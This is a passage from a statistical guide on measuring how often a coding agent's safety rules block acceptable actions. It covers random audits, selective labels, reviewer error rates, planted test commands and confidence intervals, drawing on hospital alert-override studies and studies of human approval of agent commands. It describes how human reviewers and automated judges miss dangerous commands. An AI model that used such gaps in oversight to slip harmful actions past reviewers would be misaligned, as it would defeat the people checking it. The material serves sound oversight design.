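An estimate from a random sample also depends on how accurately reviewers judge each item. Meta may have two people label the same item and a third settle any disagreement. In the insurance audit, coding specialists checked each denial against the coverage rules, and a physician read the medical records when the answer depended on whether the patient needed the treatment. If the physician thought the treatment was necessary or wanted a second opinion, three physicians discussed the case until they agreed. The insurers supplied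 the records, and the auditors couldn't confirm that nothing was missing.

### Correcting the estimate without an audit

Medical researchers call a related problem *verification bias*. Doctors usually take a biopsy for prostate cancer only when a blood test result is above a threshold, so they learn little about whether men below it have cancer. In 1983 Begg and Greenes proposed a correction that estimates the missing biopsy results from the verified patients. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes it for breast cancer diagnosis. If 80% of verified patients with a positive test have the disease, the method assumes that 80% of unverified patients with a positive test do too.

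In this simple form, the correction doesn't change the estimate in the example. Every block is a "positive test", so the method applies the 90% found among appealed blocks to the other 900 and returns 90%. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that a test's predictive values, the counterpart of the wrong-block share, are already unbiased if the choice of whom to verify depends only on the test result, but biased if it also depends on other information about the patient.

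The fuller version of the method uses whatever else is on record. Suppose the log shows whether the user was watching the session:

| Session | Blocks | Appealed | Found wrong | Estimated wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User watching | 200 | 80 | 76 (95%) | 190 |
| Unattended | 800 | 20 | 14 (70%) | 560 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 750 |

The estimate falls from 90% to 75%, close to the true 72%, because the raw appeals came mostly from watched sessions. It relies on the assumption that, among blocks with the same recorded facts, a wrong block is as likely to be reviewed as a correct one. Economists rely on the same assumption when they apply an experiment's results to a wider population. Andrews and Oster (2017), in *Weighting for External Validity*, note that reweighting solves the problem if the sample and the population differ only in variables the researcher observed, but that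 in many cases they also differ in others.

For safety rules, the assumption will often fail. For example, a user might appeal because they know the branch is a throwaway, which the log doesn't record. A team can check the assumption by auditing some unappealed blocks. In the table, the correction implies that 660 of the 900 unappealed blocks (73%) are wrong. The audit of 90 found 70%, which is well within sampling error. If the audit had found 40%, the team should have discarded the correction and used the audit's estimate.

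Large weights are another weakness. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* warns that such corrections are unreliable when a study finds only a few cases that the test missed. Suppose a team audits 1,000 of the 99,000 actions that the example rule let through. It should expect to find about one of the 120 misses, and each miss it finds counts as 99. The estimated miss rate would be 0% if the team found none, 26% if it found one and 41% if it found two, and all three results are quite likely.

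### Amazon's five rules

Feedback can become less representative even if everyone has the same chance to give it. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives* studies five rules in CodeGuru Reviewer, a tool that comments on changed code at Amazon. For developers who had opted in and had received at least one recommendation from a rule, the researchers tracked later code reviews for up to 12 months. They kept only reviews with code the rule could apply to. In each of these, the developer had left a recommendation unfixed, fixed it before merging, or written compliant code from the start. The researchers call the last case a true negative.

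| Rule | What the developer should do | Recommendations | Reactions | Negative reactions | Developers who left at least half unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Close file streams | 1,106 | 266 (24%) | 15% | 19% |
| R2 | Handle failed queue operations | 899 | 140 (16%) | 18% | 46% |
| R3 | Handle failed database operations | 1,852 | 263 (14%) | 25% | 28% |
| R4 | Name a storage location's expected owner | 5,086 | 647 (13%) | 38% | 81% |
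| R5 | Specify which web requests a method accepts | 1,067 | 125 (12%) | 10% | 38% |

The last column describes how developers with at least three relevant reviews behaved after the first one. About six recommendations in seven got no reaction, though reactions were still more common than on Google's Tricorder, where fewer than 1% of findings got a click. Some reactions were free-text comments, which a language model sorted into positive and negative with just over 80% accuracy.

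R4 comes last in both comments and behaviour, but the two measures conflict for R2 and R3, which are similar rules for operations sent in batches. R3 has a larger share of negative reactions than R2, yet far fewer developers kept ignoring it. According to the researchers, developers who agreed with R3 learned to write compliant code and stopped receiving recommendations, so the later comments came mostly from people who disagreed with it.

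R1 shows how this affects the fix rate. The first time the rule fired, 142 of 246 developers (58%) fixed the problem. Only 62 of the 246 later wrote relevant code again. Of these, 48 wrote it correctly without help, 4 fixed it after a recommendation and 10 left it unfixed. Someone who saw only the recommendations would see the fix rate halve to 29% (4 of 14) and conclude that developers were losing patience with R1, even though 52 of the 62 ended up with compliant code.

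The fix rate for all five rules soon settled at around 20%, so it no longer distinguished the good rules from the bad. That 20% appears to be a share of all relevant reviews, including those where the code already complied, so some of the fall comes from counting reviews with nothing to fix. Some developers did not fix code that R4 flagged because another service or the user supplied the storage location, and they could not know who owned it.

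The researchers warn that they did not intend any of the results to be statistically significant. They did not control which rules were available or which developers took part, and few people used the same functions repeatedly. The study makes a plausible case that people who agree drop out of the feedback, but its percentages are too uncertain to apply to other rules.

The same thing could easily happen with a coding agent. Suppose 100 users each trigger the deletion rule once in January, and 30 of them object that it blocked them wrongly. By February, 50 of the other 70 have learned to name the branches they want deleted, so the rule no longer blocks them. If the remaining 50 users each trigger it again and the same 30 object, the objection rate has doubled from 30% to 60% even though the rule hasn't changed.

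A random audit doesn't remove this effect, because it samples only the blocks that still occur. It would correctly measure February's wrong-block share, which may really have risen. To tell whether the rule has gotten worse, the team also needs to count how often users wrote a relevant command that passed, as the Amazon researchers did.

### Outcomes that a block prevents

When a block stands, the action never runs, so nobody can observe whether it would have done damage. Lakkaraju and colleagues described this difficulty in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. The *label*, or recorded answer for each case, is missing for everyone the judge keeps in jail, and the people released are not a random sample of defendants.

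Suppose reviewers overturn 800 of the example rule's 1,000 blocks and uphold 200. Of the 800 actions that go ahead, 80 do damage. Judging by the recorded outcomes, 90% of blocks are wrong. But if the 200 actions that stayed blocked were all harmful, only 72% of blocks are wrong. The recorded outcomes become more misleading as reviewers get better at spotting danger.

Standard corrections work badly here because, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out, they assume every case has a real chance of getting a label. When experts consistently refuse one kind of case, that chance is close to zero. No competent reviewer will approve a command that wipes a production database, so the log will contain no outcomes for such commands. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible answers,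 for certain ways of scoring errors, when the decision-maker sees information that isn't on record. To get a single estimate, it has to assume that selection depends only on recorded facts and that every kind of case has some chance of selection.

An audit avoids part of the problem because its reviewers judge whether an action was acceptable without waiting for a result. The physicians in the insurance audit decided from the records whether a scan was necessary, although nobody could say what would have happened to the patient without it. But the estimate then depends on the reviewers' judgement.

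Where mistakes are easy to undo, a team can also collect outcomes by letting some doubtful actions go ahead. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, weighs the losses from learning this way against the later benefit. In the simplest case, which ignores differences between individuals, the best policy is an approval threshold that becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. Early approvals justify some extra risk because the team learns more from them than from later ones. This approach could suit a rule against deleting temporary files. For a rule against sending customer data outside the company, one bad release could do more harm than all the knowledge gained would justify.

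### A sampling plan

Every rule needs a small random sample of its unappealed blocks, even if nobody complains about the rule. Rules that rarely trigger and rules against severe harm need a larger fraction. The insurance auditors similarly sampled the smaller group more heavily, drawing 250 denied treatment requests and 250 denied payments. They estimated that there were 12,273 denied treatment requests and 160,378 denied payments, so a proportional sample of 500 would have included only about 36 treatment requests.

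Here is a possible month for a team that can afford 175 careful reviews:

| Rule | Unappealed blocks | Reviewed | Selection probability | Found wrong | Estimated wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch deletion (the running example) | 900 | 90 | 0.1 | 63 | 630 |
| Unknown web address | 12,000 | 60 | 0.005 | 12 | 2,400 |
| Production database | 25 | 25 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

At a flat rate of 1%, the team would have reviewed about 120 blocks for the web-address rule, nine for branch deletion and most likely none for the production database. The unequal rates let the team learn something about each rule, but it has to keep the selection probabilities so that it can weight the blocks when it combines the results. Of the 175 reviewed blocks, 80 (46%) are wrong, but the weighted estimate for all 12,925 unappealed blocks is 23%.

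The gate should randomly choose blocks for review as they happen, before anyone knows whether the user will appeal, and save the context immediately. It should store the selection probability with each block, because the team may change the rate partway through the month. If the user appeals a selected block, that block moves to the appealed group, which the team reviews in full. Retries of one command should count as a single action in the random selection.

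Reviewers won't be able to judge some of the selected blocks, and the team should report these instead of quietly replacing them with easier ones. If reviewers can't decide on 10 of the 90 blocked branch deletions and find that 56 of the other 80 were wrongly blocked, the share of wrong blocks in the sample is between 56/90 and 66/90, or 62% and 73%, before allowing for sampling error.

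## How far a reviewer's decision can be trusted

Even a random sample of blocks gives a misleading estimate if its reviewers make many mistakes. The overturn rate is based on reviewers' decisions, so it can differ from the wrong-block share, which depends on which actions were acceptable. Hospital researchers have measured this difference by going back to patients' records and judging each override again.

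### Two alerts with the same override rate

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts. In one of these, by Nanji and colleagues, doctors seeing outpatients overrode two kinds of alert almost equally often:

| Alert | Overridden | Appropriate overrides, as a share of overrides | Appropriate overrides, as a share of all alerts |
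|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 71% |
| Kidney dosing | 78.0% | 12% | 9% |

A hospital that ranked its rules by override rate would treat these two alike. But if an appropriate override always means the alert was wrong, and an inappropriate one always means it was correct, then between 71% and 94% of the allergy alerts were wrong, compared with between 9% and 31% of the kidney alerts. The ranges are wide because nobody judged the alerts that doctors accepted. Across all 157,483 alerts in the study, 53% of overrides were appropriate on average, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, but that average describes neither rule. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, later found that hospital staff overrode almost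 three quarters of alerts for inpatients, and that about 40% of those overrides were not appropriate.

An appropriate override doesn't always mean the alert was wrong, because the doctor may be accepting a real risk. The studies in the review generally accepted an override if the doctor's stated reason was sound, and "will monitor as recommended" could be a sound reason. In Riyadh, Alsaidan and colleagues judged 244 of 307 overrides appropriate, but 246 of the 307 alerts had fired according to their rules. So at least 183 of the appropriate overrides were of alerts that had worked as designed, and these could be either exceptions or accepted risks.

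Some appropriate overrides also depend on promises that doctors don't keep. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* followed up 121 appropriate overrides in which the doctor had promised to monitor the patient, and the charts showed monitoring in only 43. The sample came from the 62 doctors with the highest override rates, so other doctors may have been more reliable.

Judgements of what is appropriate also vary. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined kidney-dosing alerts in the same hospital group and over the same three years as Nanji and colleagues. The override rate was almost the same, at 78.2%, but Cho and colleagues judged 29.4% of the overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in the Nanji study. They sampled only people who had received more than 20 of these alerts, which may explain part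 of the difference. The share judged appropriate seems to depend little on how often a person overrode alerts. The 25 heaviest overriders dismissed 95.0% of their alerts and the others in the sample 78.9%, yet 28.4% and 31.6% of their overrides, respectively, were judged appropriate. The two research teams probably also used different standards for what counts as appropriate.

### An emergency department in Seoul

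Most override studies examine only the alerts that doctors dismissed. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), a study of the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul, also covers alerts that doctors appeared to have followed. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the patients' records for 382 alerts and decided whether each alert had been relevant to the patient and whether the doctor had responded appropriately.

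| | Overridden | Not overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alerts | 340 | 14 | 354 |
| Relevant alerts | 15 | 13 | 28 |
| Total | 355 | 27 | 382 |

The panel considered all 340 overrides of irrelevant alerts appropriate and all 15 overrides of relevant alerts inappropriate. If a relevant alert counts as a correct block, the wrong-block share is 354 / 382, or 92.7%, and the override rate is 355 / 382, or 92.9%. The two figures are close only by luck, because two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out. Doctors followed 14 irrelevant alerts and overrode 15 relevant ones, which was more than half of all the relevant alerts.

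The hospital's log was less informative, because whether an alert was logged as overridden or followed was almost unrelated to its relevance. Fourteen of the 200 alerts logged as overridden were relevant (7%), as were 14 of the 182 logged as followed (7.7%). One reason was that doctors often deleted an order when the alert appeared and entered the same order again later, and the log recorded the deletion as compliance. Park and colleagues counted an alert as overridden if the patient received the identical prescription within 48 hours. By that definition, doctors had overridden at least 155 of the 182 "followed" alerts. A coding agent's log could have the same fault if a user rejects a command and then runs it by hand.

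The percentages describe the sample better than the department as a whole. The researchers chose 20 alerts that doctors overrode often, because they expected those to be the least relevant, and they left out drug interactions. For each alert, they took ten overridden cases and up to ten that weren't overridden, even though some alerts fired several times as often as others. With only 28 relevant alerts, the share that doctors overrode could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%. The alerts were also passive, appearing as text on the ordering screen without requiring a response from the doctor.

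The judges also often disagreed with one another. Agreement was measured by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement chance would produce. It was 0.47 on relevance and 0.28 on whether the doctor had responded appropriately. The table above does not show these disagreements because it records what the three judges settled on after discussion.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

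Anthropic ran a similar test on people who approve a coding agent's commands. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company to work in a coding environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. About 17% stopped it when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

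Anthropic was evaluating its own product. It published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default, alongside the finding that auto mode's classifier had blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own code and wouldn't lose anything if something broke, which may have made them careless. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. Fatigue may not explain the whole fall from 17% to 5%, because the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how many there were.

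Real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. This could be because people read plans but approve commands without reading them. It could also be because most commands are harmless, while a user may reject a safe plan because they want a different design. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) also points out that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of file changes give the user much more information.

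Even an attentive reviewer can misjudge a one-line command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the 290 problem reports the paper examines.

Developers' own accounts also suggest that they approve many actions without much thought. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. For reading secrets and other sensitive files, 21% said they did so, and for connecting to the internet or outside tools, 36% did. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely to often approve some type of action without close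 review as the rest (61% against 67%, a gap small enough to be chance). Those who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to do it than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers allowed for how much each person used agents. These are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers removed 380 of 583 submissions as incomplete, careless or suspicious.

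Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping review under deadline pressure. A long run of approvals may therefore mean that a user was tired or busy, so it is weak evidence that the rule was wrong each time.

Other experiments have found that people stop far more than 13.6% of bad actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who reviewed every action one at a time blocked roughly 60% of these seven. A second group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and blocked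 only about 40%. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group, people had personally approved 133. They saw about 11 prompts each, compared with 18 in the first group, so fewer interruptions didn't make them stricter. Some of the approvals may have been sensible, because an action can go beyond a request without being harmful.

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. About a third of the commands were threats, and players missed one in three of them despite knowing to look for them. Many who did better were blocking more of everything. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five of the safe commands. The game shows that a reviewer on high alert wrongly blocks more safe commands, though it wasn't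 a controlled study.

### Correcting the overturn rate

If a team knows how often its reviewers make each kind of mistake, it can work backwards from the overturn rate to the wrong-block share. Let *q* be the overturn rate and *w* the wrong-block share. Let *a* be the chance that a reviewer overturns a wrong block, and *b* the chance that a reviewer overturns a correct one. (In the discussion of appeals, *a* and *b* stood for the chances that someone appeals.) Overturned blocks come from both groups:

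*q* = *aw* + *b*(1 − *w*)

Solving for *w* gives

*w* = (*q* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. In their setting, *a* is the test's sensitivity and *b* is 1 minus its specificity.

In the running example, the rule makes 720 wrong blocks and 280 correct ones. Suppose reviewers overturn all 720 wrong blocks and 80 of the correct ones. Then *q* is 0.80, *a* is 1 and *b* is 80 / 280, or 0.286. The formula gives (0.80 − 0.286) / (1 − 0.286), or 0.72, which is the true share of wrong blocks.

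A team would normally measure *a* and *b* on a small set of carefully checked cases and apply them to a much larger log. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) does this for a scanner that looks for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. The scanner flagged 26.1% of the add-ons. On a checked set of 200, it found 52 of 63 flawed add-ons and wrongly flagged 8 of 137 sound ones. The corrected share of flawed add-ons is 26.5%, almost the same as the flagged share, because missed flaws and false flags nearly cancel, as the doctors' mistakes did in Seoul.

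The correction works much less well when reviewers approve almost everything. Suppose a rule has an overturn rate of 97%, the same as the approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, and suppose its users approve dangerous commands as often as Anthropic's testers did, so *b* is 0.864. The answer then depends on how often they approve acceptable commands:

| *a* | Wrong-block share |
|---|---|
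| 1.00 | 78% |
| 0.99 | 84% |
| 0.98 | 91% |
| 0.97 | 100% |

If *a* were below 0.97, the formula would give more than 100%, which is impossible, so at least one of the inputs would have to be wrong. Anthropic's trial provides *b* but not *a*, because Anthropic hasn't published how often the testers approved harmless commands. The estimate ranges from 78% to 100% entirely because of a three-percentage-point difference in *a* that nobody has measured.

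The formula also multiplies errors in *q* by 1 / (*a* − *b*). With the attentive reviewers in the running example, the multiplier is 1.4. With *b* at 0.864, it is between 7.4 and 9.4. If *a* is 1 and the true overturn rate is 96% instead of 97%, the estimate falls from 78% to 71%.

Using the trial's *b* for real users is an assumption, and the answer is very sensitive to it. Keep *q* at 0.97 and *a* at 1:

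| Reviewers behave like | *b* | Wrong-block share |
|---|---|---|
| Yan's participants who approved each action | 0.40 | 95% |
| Anthropic's testers early in a session | 0.83 | 82% |
| Anthropic's testers overall | 0.864 | 78% |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts | 0.95 | 40% |

A developer working on their own company's code could resemble any of these people at different times of day. The 97% figure also covers all permission prompts, not just the blocks of one rule. Harmful commands are presumably rare among ordinary prompts. If so, nearly every prompt concerns an acceptable action, and *q* is almost the same as *a*. The 97% would then show that people approve about 97% of acceptable commands, but it would not measure how well they spot dangerous ones.

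Reviewer fatigue can also make a rule seem to be getting worse. Suppose reviewers overturn all 720 wrong blocks in the running example. If they uphold 17% of the correct blocks, the overturn rate is 95.2%, and if they uphold 5%, it is 98.6%. A team that saw this increase might relax the rule, when the only change was that reviewers were paying less attention.

The formula assumes that *a* and *b* are the same in the log as in the checked cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption as a limitation of its automated judge, which compared 65,704 pairs of review comments after being checked on 164. The assumption is harder to defend for human reviewers, since Anthropic's testers changed within a single session. An average *b* is good enough if the checked cases reach the same reviewers at the same points in a session as real harmful actions do.

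If *q* is lower than *b*, the formula gives an impossible negative estimate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes for disease screening. Researchers often replace a negative result with zero, but for a safety rule it's better to treat it as a sign that *b* was measured on the wrong people or the wrong cases. Uncertainty intervals around the corrected figure can also mislead. In one simulation in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), only 59% of the intervals contained the true value of 1%.

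The formula gives no estimate when reviewers respond to every block in the same way. A user who approves everything has *a* = *b* = 1, so the formula becomes 0 / 0. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports a similar case, in which an automated judge checked a food-ordering agent. The judge's pass-or-fail gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects in them. No correction can recover the defect rate from those decisions alone. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the gate again failed none, but the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of them. The notes never affected the gate's decision. A team whose users approve everything should likewise look for signals outside the decision, such as users' comments or commands they undid a minute later.

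### Planted cases

The most direct way to measure *a* and *b* is to plant cases whose right answer is known. The gate occasionally replaces a prompt with a planted one, records the decision and ensures nothing runs if the reviewer approves. Harmful planted cases measure *b*, and acceptable ones measure *a*. The acceptable cases should be actions the rule blocks in practice, such as past blocks that a careful review found to be wrong, because obviously harmless commands would make the estimate of *a* too high.

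A modest number of planted commands can be enough if reviewers are reasonably attentive. Suppose a team plants 100 harmful commands and reviewers approve 29. The 95% interval for *b* is then about 0.21 to 0.38. If the overturn rate is 80% and *a* is 1, the wrong-block share is between about 67% and 75%. Anthropic's trial had ten times as many planted commands, and its interval for *b* is narrower, at 0.84 to 0.88. But at an overturn rate of 97%, the wrong-block share could still be anywhere from 74% to 81%, even if *a* is exactly 1.

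Planted cases give a misleading estimate of how often reviewers catch harmful actions if the cases are easier or harder to recognise than real ones. Catching a command to wipe the whole disk doesn't show that a reviewer can spot a leak inside an ordinary-looking script. Planting too many cases also changes how reviewers behave. Those who expect a test every few minutes will look harder, as the players in the browser game did, and may relax once the tests stop.

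A subtler error arises when reviewers deliberately overturn correct blocks because the user has knowingly accepted the risk. Planted cases miss these decisions and measure only mistakes, because a user can't have accepted the risk of a planted command that nobody asked for. Suppose 70 of the 80 correct blocks that reviewers overturned in the running example were accepted risks and only 10 were mistakes. Reviewers then wrongly approved 10 of the other 210 correct blocks, so the planted cases would put *b* at about 0.05, and the formula would give a wrong-block share of 79% instead of 72%. Setting the 70 accepted risks aside before applying the formula corrects this. Of the remaining 930 blocks, reviewers overturned 730, or 78.5%, and the formula correctly estimates that 720 of the 930 were wrong. Adding the 70 back as correct blocks gives 72% again. The correction depends on reviewers having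 recorded their reasons honestly.

### Blind second reviews

In a blind second review, another person judges the same block without seeing the first decision. Someone who knows that a colleague approved a command may look for reasons to agree. If the second reviewer also has better information and no deadline, their judgement can serve as the *reference review*, which the team uses as the standard for checking ordinary reviewers. The team can then estimate *a* and *b* from real blocks instead of invented ones.

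Sometimes reviewers can only be partly blinded. Cho and colleagues' reviewers knew that some of the overrides came from people who overrode most alerts, but they didn't know any individual's override rate. Reviewing every case twice can also be impractical. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a pharmacist read the charts for 338 overrides, and a physician independently checked 80 of them.

A second review fails when both reviewers lack the same information. Two people who see only "python3 setup.py" will both approve it, but their agreement isn't evidence that the script is safe. The second reviewer needs to open the file as it was at the time of the block and find out what running it would have done. A second review also fails when both reviewers rely on the same false rule. If a company tells every reviewer that test databases never contain customer data, and one test database does,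 further reviews based on that rule will repeat the mistake.

### What agreement measures

When two people have judged the same blocks, the simplest measure is how often they agree. This can be high for reviewers who aren't reading at all. Suppose two users each approve 97% of prompts at random. They will agree on 94% of them, nearly always because both approved. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

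kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two random users, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 94%, so kappa is zero.

The Seoul result shows why the correction matters when one answer is rare. Suppose two judges each call 28 of the 382 alerts relevant. By chance, they would agree on 86% of alerts. A kappa of 0.47 means they actually agree on about 93%. Despite this high overall agreement, they agree on only about 14 relevant alerts, and each picks another 14 or so that the other rejects. For a safety rule, the rare answer is often the important one, so a team should separately report how often reviewers agree on harmful blocks.

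Poly and colleagues found kappas between 0.79 and 0.97 in the hospital studies they reviewed. Alsaidan and colleagues' two assessors reached 0.62 on whether the alert should have appeared and 0.71 on the override. Reviewers can reach a high kappa by agreeing on the criteria first. Cho and colleagues revised their criteria until reviewers agreed on more than 90% of a trial set of 50 overrides, then reached a kappa of 0.93 in the main study.

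Reviewers can agree closely and still be wrong. Nanji and colleagues' reviewers had a kappa of 0.89 and judged 12% of kidney-alert overrides appropriate, while Cho and colleagues' reviewers had a kappa of 0.93 and judged 29.4% appropriate. At least some of that difference probably comes from how each team defined the question. When two reviewers contradict each other on the same block, at least one is wrong, so a low kappa shows that the reviewers need clearer criteria or more information before anyone uses their decisions to estimate *a* and *b*.

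### Several reviewers and no known answers

Sometimes a team has no planted cases and no reference review, but several people have judged the same blocks. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each person's accuracy from the pattern of answers alone. They had in mind doctors who record different findings for the same patient. Applied to a safety rule, the method works like this:

1. Take the majority decision on each block as a first guess at whether the block was wrong.
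2. Compare each reviewer with these guesses to estimate that reviewer's own *a* and *b*.
3. Use those values to recalculate the probability that each block was wrong, giving more weight to reviewers who appear more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The result is the share of the rule's blocks that are wrong, and an error rate for each reviewer. Reviewers who approve everything stop influencing the result, because they decide the same way whether a block is wrong or correct.

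The method needs at least three reviewers. With two, there are five unknowns, namely the wrong-block share and an *a* and *b* for each reviewer. Two reviewers' decisions can combine in four ways, but only three of the four shares are independent because they add up to 100%. With three reviewers, there are seven unknowns and seven independent shares. A coding agent's prompt usually has only one reviewer, so a team would have to show a saved copy of the block to at least two more people.

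The method also works only if reviewers are usually right. Their decisions would fit the calculation equally well if everyone were mostly wrong and the correct answers were reversed. Starting from the majority decision means assuming that reviewers are mostly right.

The hardest condition to meet is that reviewers make their mistakes independently. Among wrong blocks, and separately among correct ones, one reviewer's error must not make another's more likely. Suppose that 100 of the 280 harmful actions in the running example are hidden behind ordinary script names, and that all three reviewers approve every one. The model will classify these 100 actions as wrong blocks. Its estimate of the wrong-block share will be close to 82% instead of 72%, and its estimates of all three reviewers' accuracy will be too high. Adding a fourth reviewer who sees the same one-line prompt would make the model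 assign a higher probability to the wrong answer. To find such an error, someone has to open the scripts behind a random sample of the unanimous approvals.

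## Calculating the estimate and its uncertainty

Even if reviewers judge every block correctly, a small sample can contain a higher or lower share of wrong blocks than the rule produces overall. If a team reviews 20 randomly chosen blocks and finds 18 wrong, the best single estimate of the wrong-block share is 90%, but a rule with a true share of 75% would produce 18 or more wrong blocks in such a sample about 9% of the time. A 95% confidence interval shows this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true share in 95% of samples.

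### Intervals for small samples

The textbook 95% interval is *s* ± 1.96 × √[*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*], where *s* is the share of reviewed blocks that were wrong and *n* is the number of reviews. For 18 out of 20, it runs from 77% to 103%, although a share can't exceed 100%. For 20 out of 20, it has zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show both faults in real results from a 20-question test of how well AI models use tools. They also simulated 100-question tests for which they knew the true value, and the interval contained it only 92.5% of the time.

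Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the textbook formula for tests of language models, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works when a test has thousands of questions. But a single safety rule may get only a few dozen careful reviews a month, so their warning applies here. One of the methods they recommend instead is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. It keeps every possible share under which the observed result would be unsurprising:

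centre = (*s* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = [*z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*)] × √[*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With 18 wrong blocks out of 20, the centre is (0.9 + 0.096) / 1.192, or 0.836. The half-width is 1.644 × √(0.0045 + 0.0024), or 0.137. The interval runs from about 70% to 97%. If the rule makes 1,000 blocks a month, it could be stopping between about 30 and 300 harmful actions a month.

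| Reviews | 50% found wrong | 70% found wrong | 90% found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% to 70% | 48% to 85% | 70% to 97% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 60% to 78% | 83% to 94% |
| 500 | 46% to 54% | 66% to 74% | 87% to 92% |

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many reviews. A team needs about 320 reviews to estimate a share near 70% to within five percentage points either way.

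These intervals treat the reviewed blocks as a sample of everything the rule might block, including next month's actions, which is appropriate for deciding whether to change the rule. A team that only wants to describe last month's 1,000 blocks, and has reviewed 500 of them, can multiply the interval's width by √(1 − 500/1,000), or about 0.71. If the team sampled some blocks more heavily than others, it needs to weight the results and use an interval that accounts for the weights.

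### When every reviewed block was wrong

Sometimes a team reviews *n* of a rule's blocks and finds no correct ones. If *c* is the true share of correct blocks, the chance of this result is (1 − *c*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *c* that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *c* the logarithm of 1 − *c* is close to −*c*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Similarly, if none of *n* reviewed blocks was wrong, the 95% upper limit on the wrong-block share is about 3/*n*.

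If all 60 blocks in a review sample were wrong, that shows that at most 5% of the rule's blocks are correct. (The Wilson interval gives 6%, because it allows for error in both directions.) For a rule that makes 1,000 blocks a month, up to 50 of them could still be stopping harmful actions. Finding no correct blocks in 3,000 reviews would lower the limit to 0.1%, or one harmful action a month, but the team would have to review every block for three months. A production-database rule that blocks 25 actions a month would take ten years to make 3,000 blocks. Reviews alone therefore can't show that a rarely triggered rule never stops anything harmful, and whether the remaining possibility matters depends on how bad the harm would be.

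Finding a single correct block raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, or roughly 8% for 60 reviews. The limit also assumes that reviewers recognise a harmful action when they see one. If they would miss half of the harmful actions, the limit after finding no correct blocks is 6/*n*.

### Borrowing strength from other rules

A company with many rules will have few reviews for some of them. Suppose all 4 reviewed blocks by rule C were wrong, and 180 of the 200 reviewed blocks by rule D were wrong. C has the higher raw share of wrong blocks, 100% against 90%, but four reviews are weak evidence that its true share is that high. The company's other rules can help because they show what wrong-block shares are typical.

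The *beta-binomial model* puts this into numbers. It treats each rule's true share as a draw from a common distribution, called a beta distribution, and the reviewed blocks as random draws from that rule. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, describe the beta distribution. Its average is *a* / (*a* + *b*), and a larger total means that the rules resemble one another more closely. After reviewing a rule, the team estimates its share as

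(*a* + wrong blocks) / (*a* + *b* + reviewed blocks)

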